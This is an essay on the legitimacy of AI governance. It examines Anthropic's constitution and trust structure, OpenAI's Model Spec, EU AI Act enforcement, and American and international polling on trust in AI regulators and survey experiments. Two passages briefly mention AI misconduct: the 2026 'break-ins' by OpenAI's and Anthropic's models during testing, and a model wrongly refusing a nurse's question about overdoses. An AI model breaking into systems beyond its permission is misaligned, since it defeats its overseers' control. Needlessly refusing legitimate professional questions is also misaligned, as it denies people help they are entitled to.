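Few people vote based on a candidate's views on AI, so governments learn little from elections about what the public wants from it. A more direct approach is to ask people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a sample of about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI model. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. According to Abiri, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

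The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half, and the public's set put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Abiri calls the other half divergence. He also complains that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 never mentions the experiment, which is a fair criticism. But the overlap figure doesn't mean that the public rejected half of Anthropic's rules, since people may leave out a principle they simply didn't think of.

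Asking 1,000 people doesn't give them authority over everyone else, because nobody elected them. Anthropic also remained free to ignore what they wrote. A legislature could solve part of the problem by commissioning the exercise itself, for instance as a citizens' assembly, and committing to answer its recommendations in public. The participants would then be advising a legislature that had the authority to decide.

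### Reasons that everyone could accept

Under another test, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, power is justified only if each person subject to it could reasonably accept the reasons for it. A company could justify making its model refuse to help create a pathogen, because everyone has an interest in avoiding infection. But it couldn't cite its chief executive's religion to justify making the model refuse to discuss contraception, because people of other faiths have no reason to accept that justification.

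Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out for themselves that those in power hold and use that power properly. A company that keeps its reasons secret can't meet this requirement, however good those reasons are. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that automated decisions look arbitrary when nobody can explain them, even if they are correct.

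But people disagree so deeply that hardly any rule would pass the test unless somebody dismissed some objectors as unreasonable, and whoever did that would hold a great deal of power. The fact that people *could* accept a reason also doesn't mean they have accepted it. The best reply is to apply the test to the procedure for making decisions instead of to every decision. People who disagree about what an AI model should refuse may still agree that an elected body should decide after hearing the evidence. Applied this way, the test supports democratic law and adds a duty to explain, which companies can meet without waiting for legislation.

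### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic has tried to keep its investors from controlling its most important decisions. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law therefore requires it to balance that purpose with its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes two further protections. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

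Anthropic's public shareholders will have very little influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their votes will decide how the founders' share votes only if most of the founders can't agree. The founders' share lapses once their joint holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Investors have little ground for complaint, since they can read these terms before they buy, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock. But investors can't consent on behalf of other people affected by how the company's AI is used.

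The people Claude affects have no vote. The four sitting trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that trustees elect their own successors. It also noted in early October that the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders couldn't check what the trustees may do or who can remove them.

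The trust's majority was also weaker in practice than on paper. At the time of the post, it could choose four of the seven directors but had left one of those seats empty, so its directors held only three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive could break most ties. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees can still resist the founders acting alone.

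This structure may well stop investors from pushing for quick profits at the expense of safety, and few companies offer that protection. But it moves authority from shareholders to founders and trustees, not to the public. Anthropic could improve its case by publishing the trust agreement and a record of any time the trust's directors blocked something management wanted.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

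OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers who build on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users give instructions within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

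OpenAI defends this chain of command on principle. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. A model that mostly follows its users takes sides between their values less often, so its behaviour is easier to justify to people who disagree. But OpenAI still decides when the model should stop following users. If a user wants help with a legal but dangerous experiment, OpenAI makes a moral judgement either way, whether the model helps or refuses.

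Claude's constitution has a similar hierarchy, with Anthropic above developers and users. Abiri objects that being open about this hierarchy doesn't give it democratic authorisation, because publishing a document doesn't make the company accountable to the people it governs. The same is true of OpenAI. Publication is still valuable because anyone can compare a model's behaviour with the text and see whether the company has kept its word. But Lazar's standard for fair procedure also includes a way to contest decisions and a review that can remove people for persistent misconduct. If a model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, she can look up the rule, but the Spec provides no independent body she can appeal to.

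Companies can also change their published rules or limit where they apply. Anthropic told TIME magazine that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same constitution. Abiri also cites OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort in 2024. The company announced personalised ads in January 2026. This is evidence that a company's policy can change within two years without anyone outside having to agree. It is at most mild evidence of bad faith, because calling ads a last resort didn't rule them out.

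### Limits that companies set for themselves

A company doesn't need anyone's permission to stop building something. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals would impose no new danger on anybody if they agreed not to take AI past a certain level, as Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November. Their right to choose that level is still open to question, because any limit on capability also marks how far the companies think they may go, and so how much risk everyone else has to bear. It may also affect how long patients wait for treatments that a stronger model could find.

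Altman and Brockman want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They don't name anyone to check this, so for now the companies would judge their own evidence. Competitors who agree on how good their products may become also have a conflict of interest, because they could choose a limit that suits the leaders and shuts out newcomers. Constantin reports OpenAI's argument that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies aren't left behind. That is a good reason for a limit that binds everyone, which a voluntary agreement can't guarantee.

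OpenAI's leaders seem to accept part of this criticism, since they would let society choose the level. In September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. If they mean it, companies should supply measurements and propose a limit, and legislatures should decide whether to adopt it. A voluntary limit is still worth having in the meantime, as a factory can cut its pollution before the law requires it. The companies would get credit for restraint, but they would not gain a lasting right to choose the level.

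### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has much better democratic credentials than any company's charter, because an elected parliament and the governments of the member states passed it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The maximum fine for large companies is 3% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *Article 101*).

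These rules give companies a fair hearing. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises procedures, in force since 10 August 2026, that let companies reply in writing to preliminary findings, access the file and protect confidential information. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have far more ways to contest a Commission decision than their users have to contest a model's refusal.

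The Commission has few results so far. It has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August, and its first big test is last summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It asked both companies for more information in October. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their answers and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission may also lack the power to act, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

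The Commission was asking about incidents that the companies had themselves disclosed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates accountability as "strained" when a regulator depends on self-reporting, and reserves "strong" for arrangements with an independent forum and a record of enforcement. On that scale the EU has strong authorisation but, for now, strained accountability. Four months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission would give much better evidence that it can supervise these companies by using its evaluation powers to find a serious unreported problem than by asking more questions.

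### Decisions that cross borders

Even a perfect European law would leave most of the world without a say. Claude is used in dozens of countries, but Abiri notes that a team in San Francisco chose its values, and the public experiment of 2023 consulted only Americans. American law wouldn't solve this either. Abiri cites several news reports that the US military used Claude to help identify targets during its strikes on Iran in early 2026. If Congress had passed a careful law on such uses beforehand, Americans would have authorised them, but Iranians would still have had no say. Nobody expects a country to ask its enemy's permission, so protection for people on the other side has to come from treaties and from rules that each side could accept without knowing which will have the better AI.

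Under one democratic principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Applied strictly, this would give the whole world a vote on every major AI release, which is unworkable. It would also give someone who finds a chatbot irritating the same say as someone who could die in an AI-designed epidemic. A more practical version would protect everyone from serious harm and give them somewhere to take complaints, while leaving less dangerous choices to each country.

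Countries can already refuse a model or demand changes to it. This protects them fairly well against a chatbot whose values they dislike, but not against a virus or a cyberattack that someone abroad prepared with the same model. Small countries also have little bargaining power, because a company can leave. The EU's market is large enough that a company might prefer to follow EU rules everywhere. That could make people in Kenya safer, which would be good, but they would have had no say in those rules.

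An international body could do better without being a world parliament. Buchanan and Keohane argued that such an institution can be legitimate if democratic states continue to consent to it, it respects basic rights, it does more good than any feasible alternative, and outsiders can scrutinise it. The Security Council, where Altman made his appeal, is a doubtful candidate. An agreement there would bind the United States and China, home to the leading developers, but as permanent members either could veto any rule it disliked, and most of the countries that would bear the consequences have no permanent seat. A new body would need to let those countries examine its evidence and bring complaints, and the United States and China would have to accept scrutiny from governments that have little to offer them in return.

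## How much does the public trust those in charge of AI?

Pollsters rarely ask whether a company or regulator has the right to make a decision, though surveys could measure perceived legitimacy this way. They ask how much people trust the company or regulator, which is a different question. Trust also depends on the role being asked about. Someone may distrust the companies that build AI, have some confidence in the government to regulate them, worry about the same government using AI to decide benefit claims, and prefer independent experts to all of them.

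### Americans' trust in AI companies

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American survey on AI that Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, ran in February 2026. Several more polls followed in the autumn. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) a few days after that poll ended. Navigator Research, a progressive group that also publishes advice on political messaging, then published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) presents a University of Southern California (USC) survey, and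 *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) gives a newer figure from Pew.

| Source | Date and sample | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Same survey | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% little or none |
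| Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Which party would do a better job of handling AI | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October 2026 | Up to three bodies most trusted to regulate AI | 48% independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies |
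| Millman | October 2026, 2,980 adults | Trust in big tech to do what is best for society on data centres | 71% none at all |
| Ludwig | November 2026 | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% confident |

On every question about companies, more people expressed distrust than trust, but the strength of the distrust varied widely. In Pew's February survey, 21% had no confidence at all in companies to use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and USC found that 71% had none in big tech and data centres. These differences probably reflect what each question asked about more than a hardening of opinion over eight months. Someone may expect a company to write decent software but also expect its data centre to raise local electricity bills.

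Many people also had to judge leaders they had never heard of. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 65% were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% with Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. Far more people had an opinion of Elon Musk (56% unfavourable) and Mark Zuckerberg (53% unfavourable), so answers about "the leaders of AI companies" may mostly reflect views of those two, even though far more Americans use Altman's ChatGPT than either man's chatbot. But Altman and Amodei were also unpopular among the people who knew them, so leaders wouldn't necessarily earn more trust by becoming better known.

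Pollsters also differ in whether they ask about trust or trustworthiness. In YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, respondents judge the leaders of major AI companies. Pew, in its question about responsible use, asks what companies will do. A respondent could think a chief executive is honest but expect competition to force the company to cut corners.

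Americans have less confidence in tech leaders than in some other groups. The Pew Research Center found that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Ludwig reports that tech leaders ranked below every other group in the November survey, but their ranking depends on when Pew asks and which groups it asks about. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked the same question about elected officials in October 2025, only about 28% were confident in them.

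### Trust in governments as regulators

The share of Americans with at least some confidence in their government to regulate AI fell only slightly, from 29% in August 2024 to 25% in February 2026, according to the full results from the Pew Research Center (2026). But Democrats replaced Republicans as the more skeptical party, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By 2026, with a Republican president, the figures were 61% and 74%. These answers seem to largely reflect people's confidence in whoever holds office.

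Many Americans don't trust either party on AI. In Navigator's poll, 32% chose the Democrats and 23% the Republicans, while 44% chose neither or were unsure. The Democrats' lead was smaller in AP-NORC's poll. Navigator's progressive leaning might partly explain the difference, but its question also named Donald Trump alongside the Republicans. Approval of Trump's handling of AI was similar in the two polls, at 33% in Navigator's and 31% in AP-NORC's.

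People in many other countries are more confident in their own governments. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, conducted between January and April 2025, along with American data. Pew asked how much people trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust in their own country and 32% had little or none. The share with at least some trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

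A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This is awkward for global governance because the American and Chinese governments have the most direct power over the leading developers. People don't always trust their own country most. Among Nigerians, 46% trusted Nigeria, while 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China.

India's result shows that such answers may have little to do with AI. Only 46% of Indians had heard or read even a little about AI, so at least 43% of the population trusted India to regulate it despite having heard nothing about it or being unable to say whether they had. Their answers probably reflected their general opinion of the Indian government. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting than other people.

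### Trust in governments as users

Governments use AI as well as regulate it, and one that regulates it well may still use it badly. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers government use of AI, drawing on a 2025 survey across member countries. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The OECD counted a rating of 6 or more as confident.

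| Expected outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People are more likely to expect AI to make government more efficient than to expect it to be fair, private or open. Political scientists who study legitimacy would say that people expect somewhat better output (results) than throughput (the quality of the process). None of the six outcomes in the survey concerns input, such as whether people will have a say in which tasks the government gives to AI. Elsewhere in the survey, only 31% thought the political system gave people like them a voice in government decisions.

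Efficiency differs from the other values by a fairly modest 5 to 11 percentage points, and fewer than half the public expected even lower costs. When asked about sharing personal data with a public agency, with no mention of AI, 52% of respondents thought the agency would probably use it only for legitimate purposes. That is 20 points higher than the share who expected agencies using AI to protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse. AI may explain part of the difference, but people may also trust officials to be honest without trusting them to keep hackers out.

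Within a country, people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with more trusting people aren't necessarily more optimistic overall. In the invented example below, people who trust their government are more optimistic in both countries.

| | Share who trust government | Optimists among them | Optimists among everyone else | Optimists overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
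| Country A | 70% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Country B | 30% | 60% | 20% | 32% |

Country A has more than twice as many trusting people, but Country B is slightly more optimistic because both groups there expect more from AI. Something other than trust must differ between the countries, such as their experience of digital services or their attitudes to technology. In Norway, which usually ranks high for trust in government, over 40% of people weren't confident of any of the six outcomes. This may be because people satisfied with their public services see less to gain from changing them. A government therefore can't assume that its reputation, good or bad, will determine support for its AI.

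The OECD also used a regression to find which attitudes go with optimism, comparing people from the same country with similar age, education and familiarity with AI. People who thought the government would regulate new technology appropriately were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes than similar people who didn't. The difference was 0.40 for believing that government balances the interests of present and future generations, and 0.25 for believing that it uses personal data only for legitimate purposes. People who could explain AI to others were confident of 0.74 more outcomes than people who didn't know what it was.

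The OECD suggests that good governance and optimism about AI could reinforce each other. This may be true, but the OECD can't establish it from its regression because people answered all the questions at one time, and someone who is generally hopeful about government will give hopeful answers to most of them. The largest association is the least surprising because the question about regulating new technology gave AI as its example, so respondents were partly expressing the same opinion in both answers.

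The same caution applies to the OECD's argument that better services and more participation could raise trust. Satisfaction with administrative services was associated with 5.4 points more trust in the civil service and 4.1 points more in local government. Believing that government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation was associated with 2.0 points more trust in the national government. These associations are small, and an AI system would have to improve services or participation to have even that much effect.

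### Trust in independent experts

Independent experts came first in Navigator's list, well ahead of a new federal agency (33%), AI companies and an international organisation (21% each). Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Both findings are encouraging for anyone who wants outside bodies to test AI models.

Respondents could choose up to three bodies, yet 52% did not choose independent experts, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. "Independent experts" is also an appealing label for people respondents have never seen make a mistake. Members of a real panel would have past employers, research grants and opinions about AI, and the panel would sometimes make unpopular decisions. Pollsters would learn more by naming an existing body, saying who funds it and asking about one of its decisions.

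### What wording and timing can do

In March 2025, a Pew survey of 3,605 American adults found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In February 2026, another Pew survey found that 25% had at least some confidence in the government to do so and 67% had little or none. The surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that trust fell.

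| | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people judged | The United States, along with the EU and China | The US government |
| Word used | Trust | Confidence |
| Answers offered | A lot, some, not too much, none, not sure | A great deal, quite a bit, some, not too much, none, not sure |

People asked about "the United States" may think of courts, states and universities as well as the federal government. They may also rate it more favorably when comparing it with China, which only 13% of Americans trusted to regulate AI. The answer scales also differ, since "some" was the second most positive answer in 2025 but the third in 2026.

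Pew also asked the 2026 question in August 2024, when 62% had little or no confidence. If that share rose steadily to 67%, it would have been about 64% in March 2025, 17 points higher than the 47% Pew found with the other question. On this rough estimate, wording accounts for 17 points of the 20-point gap and time for 3. But opinion may not have changed steadily, since Republicans could have been unusually hopeful just after Trump took office. Pew could measure the effect of wording by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

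How poll results are reported can change the impression they give as much as how the questions are worded. In 2026, 5% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the government, or 25% if those with "some" confidence are included. A campaigner could accurately report either 5% or 25% as the share who are confident.

### Neutral answers and online panels

Offering a middle option also affects survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys of opinion about AI itself. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, with no middle option, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The questions differ in other ways too,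 but many people in the middle probably lean one way when they have to choose. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so that conclusion is much more reliable than any single percentage.

The OECD's headline result calls 35% of people "very skeptical" because they were not confident of any of the six outcomes. This group would also include someone who answered 5 out of 10 or "don't know" every time. Neutral and "don't know" answers made up as much as about a quarter of responses, so the 35% includes an unknown number of people who hadn't made up their minds. A government should treat them differently from convinced opponents, because clear information might help them form a view.

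The way pollsters find respondents also affects the results. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew found only 3% when it put the question to its randomly recruited panel. Pollsters can set quotas for characteristics such as age and race to make an online sample look more like the country, but quotas can't remove careless or dishonest answers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the National AI Opinion Monitor used such quotas in its summer 2026 survey.

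Random recruitment also has a weakness, because most people decline. The response rate for Pew's June 2025 survey was about 3%, after accounting for everyone who refused to join its panel, dropped out or skipped the survey. Pew adjusts its results for age, education, party and many other traits, but it can't fully adjust for a general suspicion of institutions, which may be why some people ignore a pollster's letter. If so, even the best surveys overestimate trust.

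People seem to have real opinions about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart, and measured stability with a correlation, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month, so people's opinions were about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour. Even so, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two interviews.

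### A change of opinion in autumn 2026?

Navigator found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, a net score of −9. By early October, after a month of heavy news coverage, the figures were 46% and 45%, a net score of +1. A 10-point change in a month looks like a real recovery, but it could also be chance. If *p* is the favourable share, *q* the unfavourable share and *n* the number of respondents, the standard error of a net score is:

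√{[*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²] ÷ *n*}

With 1,000 respondents in each poll, the margin of sampling error is about 3 points for each month and 4.3 points for the change between them. Even if opinion hadn't moved, the two scores could easily differ by up to about 8 points. Weighting the sample to match the population usually adds error. If it added as much as it did in Annenberg's survey, the range would grow to about 11 points, enough to cover the whole change.

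The results for smaller groups also suggest that September may have been unusual. Net favourability among men aged 55 and over rose 22 points in a month, but only to +12, compared with +10 in December 2025. Among Republicans it rose 16 points to +15, two points below its December level. Navigator's longer trends are more convincing. The share of people who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Demand for more regulation rose from 60% to 66% between December and October, which is compatible with people liking AI slightly more.

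### Why people use AI they don't trust

Use of AI has grown faster than trust in it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% who had ever used one in 2024. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%. The headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) also reported that use was rising while opinions worsened. In that poll, 76% said companies weren't open enough about how they used AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

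People can use AI without trusting it much. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe relies on it very little, because a bad answer would spoil only one dinner. Others may use AI because their job requires it. But distrust does keep some people from using it. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 54% told Pew that concern about their personal information was a major reason, and 45% said the same about inaccurate answers.

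AI companies shouldn't treat their number of users as a measure of social licence. In the USC survey, 73% of people who used AI every day said the government was doing too little to regulate it, as did 76% of people who never used it. Signing up may count as some evidence of consent on Beetham's test, but these users evidently haven't consented to whatever the company decides to do next.

### From trust to legitimacy

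Trust is a poor measure of legitimacy because it is mostly a prediction about performance. Someone who expects the government to regulate AI badly may still think it has the right to regulate, and Americans' demand for regulation suggests that this view is common. Although 67% had little or no confidence in the government as a regulator, 68% told Annenberg in the summer that it had done too little to regulate AI. In Annenberg's earlier survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% preferred the states. The remaining third were unsure, and the question had no option for neither. It still came closer to measuring legitimacy than most questions do, because it was about who should act.

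The reversal between the parties also shows that Pew's question can't separate support for an institution itself from satisfaction with what its current leaders are doing, a distinction made by the political scientist David Easton. A Democrat who lost confidence in federal AI regulation after 2024 may still accept that the president and Congress have the authority to regulate.

A better survey would ask about decisions that people dislike. Suppose a regulator orders a popular chatbot offline, and pollsters ask whether it had the right to do so. If 80% of people who agree with the order say yes but only 25% of those who disagree do, most of the regulator's apparent legitimacy comes from agreement with the order. If the figures are 80% and 65%, most people who disagree with the order still accept the regulator's authority. Asking the same question about a company that withdrew the chatbot voluntarily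 would show whether people think the company and the regulator have an equal right to decide.

What people say they would accept may differ from what they do, so researchers should also look at compliance. They could count how many firms report AI incidents on time, or how many users get around a ban. Firms may comply only because they fear a fine, so compliance is most informative when the regulator is unlikely to catch anyone. For example, a small company reporting an incident nobody else would have discovered is better evidence of legitimacy than a large company reporting one already in the newspapers.

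Appeal rates are harder to interpret as a sign of trust. If an AI system helps to refuse people a benefit and few of them appeal, the rest may accept the decision, not know that they can appeal, or expect to lose. If many appeal, the decisions may be bad, but people may also trust the appeal body to listen. A welfare office could distinguish these explanations by asking a sample of refused claimants whether they knew they could appeal and why they did or didn't. It should then ask those who appealed and lost whether they thought the hearing was fair.

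## Which AI rules and government uses of AI do people accept?

A poll can show how many people support a proposal, but not which part of it they like. Suppose 60% support a new government regulator that would make AI companies put safety first. They might care about safety, or they might mainly want the government in charge instead of the companies. A survey experiment can separate these reasons by showing a random half of respondents the original proposal and the other half the same proposal with the companies in charge. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in every other way. If support is only 52% in the second group, the 8-point difference is due to who is in charge, apart from sampling error.

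In such experiments, people generally prefer AI rules that put safety first, and they accept AI in government more readily when officials still make the decisions. Both preferences have important exceptions.

### Rules for AI companies

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented proposals that differ in several features at once. Each proposal had three features with two options each:

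- *Aim*: strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or strengthen technological innovation.
- *Authority*: government authorities write the rules, or technology firms regulate themselves.
- *Level*: each country sets its own rules, or many countries agree on them.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

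Lundgren and Tallberg measured the effect of each feature by its marginal mean, the share of proposals with that feature that people chose. People chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%. They chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation. Both groups of proposals had the same mix of authorities and levels, so those features can't explain the difference.

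Safety won direct contests more often than 56% suggests. In 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so one of the two had to win and the other had to lose. These pairs pull the marginal mean towards 50%. If *s* is the percentage of wins for safety in the other 57% of pairs, then:

0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *s* = 56.3

This makes *s* about 61%. Safety was clearly more popular, but people chose the innovation proposal in about two out of five direct contests.

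The other two preferences were much weaker. People favoured government over firms, and international over national rules, by about 3 points each. They had no clear preference between government and firms for workplace rules. They favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, by 5 points.

The preference for government may also depend on how long people have been answering questions. Compared with the first field a person considered, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The average over all three was only about 3 points, so people must have had almost no preference in the first field. They may have come to favour government as they thought about the issue, but voters with little time to think about it may never form that preference.

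Many respondents probably didn't hold strong views on these proposals. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and people chose the proposal shown first 56% of the time. Neither problem creates a false preference for safety, because the order was random and the results were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. The preferences were also mild, as prioritizing safety raised a proposal's rating by only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale.

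Lundgren and Tallberg claim that current policy is badly out of line with what the public wants. They think the American approach is close to the least popular combination, in which firms regulate themselves nationally to promote innovation. Their model predicts that people would choose this combination about 41% of the time, compared with 59% for international government rules that put safety first. But even the least popular combination had an average rating of about 4.5, above the neutral score of 4, so on average people didn't oppose it.

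The proposals also left out their drawbacks. Respondents weren't told that choosing safety might delay a medical treatment or make a product more expensive, or who might get hurt if they chose innovation. A stronger test would state a drawback, such as a year's delay to a new drug, and measure how much of the 12-point gap remained.

### Differences between countries and social groups

The table shows how many points more often people in each country chose proposals with the first option than with the second. A negative number means they preferred the second option, and "unclear" marks gaps that could easily be due to chance.

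| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 (unclear) |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (unclear) | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 (unclear) | 2 (unclear) | 5 |
| China | 1 (unclear) | 10 | −4 |

Americans strongly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred to let firms regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may look to private companies where the state is less able to govern complicated technology. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

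Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any other group that AI requires regulation, but they hardly cared whether that regulation promoted safety or innovation. Support for regulation therefore doesn't always mean support for restricting AI. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government authority and were the only group to prefer national rules. Some may have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they didn't want the government in charge.

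The Indian results are less certain because few people with little education joined the online panel. To correct for this, the survey company gave some Indian respondents about 17 times the average weight, so the estimate depends heavily on a few people. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China, but still small.

These exceptions greatly affect any claim about what "the public" wants. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed about 2,000 people in each country, so Britain counted for far more relative to its population than India did. India and China have nearly four-fifths of the seven countries' people. Weighting the countries by population would shrink the 12-point preference for safety to roughly 5 points.

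Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites, meaning people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of the three. Elites' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If this is right, officials who consult mostly people like themselves will underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

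But some of this gap may come from differences between countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group may therefore include more people from the two countries where respondents in general care less about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg also hadn't planned this comparison before collecting the data, so the finding needs to be replicated.

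Survey respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents differed little. Trust in government didn't predict whether people wanted AI regulated. This fits the US, where people want regulation from a government most of them doubt. The survey came before the 2026 break-ins by AI models, so concern about safety may have grown since.

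### AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions

A government that writes popular rules for AI companies may still use AI in ways people dislike. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied this with principal-agent theory, which is about what can go wrong when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that it can't fully supervise. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, may not be able to tell whether the wiring is safe. They expected three problems when a government gives work to AI:

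- *Assessability*: nobody can tell how the AI reaches its decisions.
- *Dependency*: the office loses the staff and knowledge it would need to take the work back.
- *Contestability*: people can't effectively challenge a decision.

The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed answers from 1,198 of them. Each person read three short descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail, with one of five versions chosen at random for each topic. In one version, people did the work. In another, AI made it faster, cheaper or more consistent. The other three described the same benefits and added a paragraph about one of the problems.

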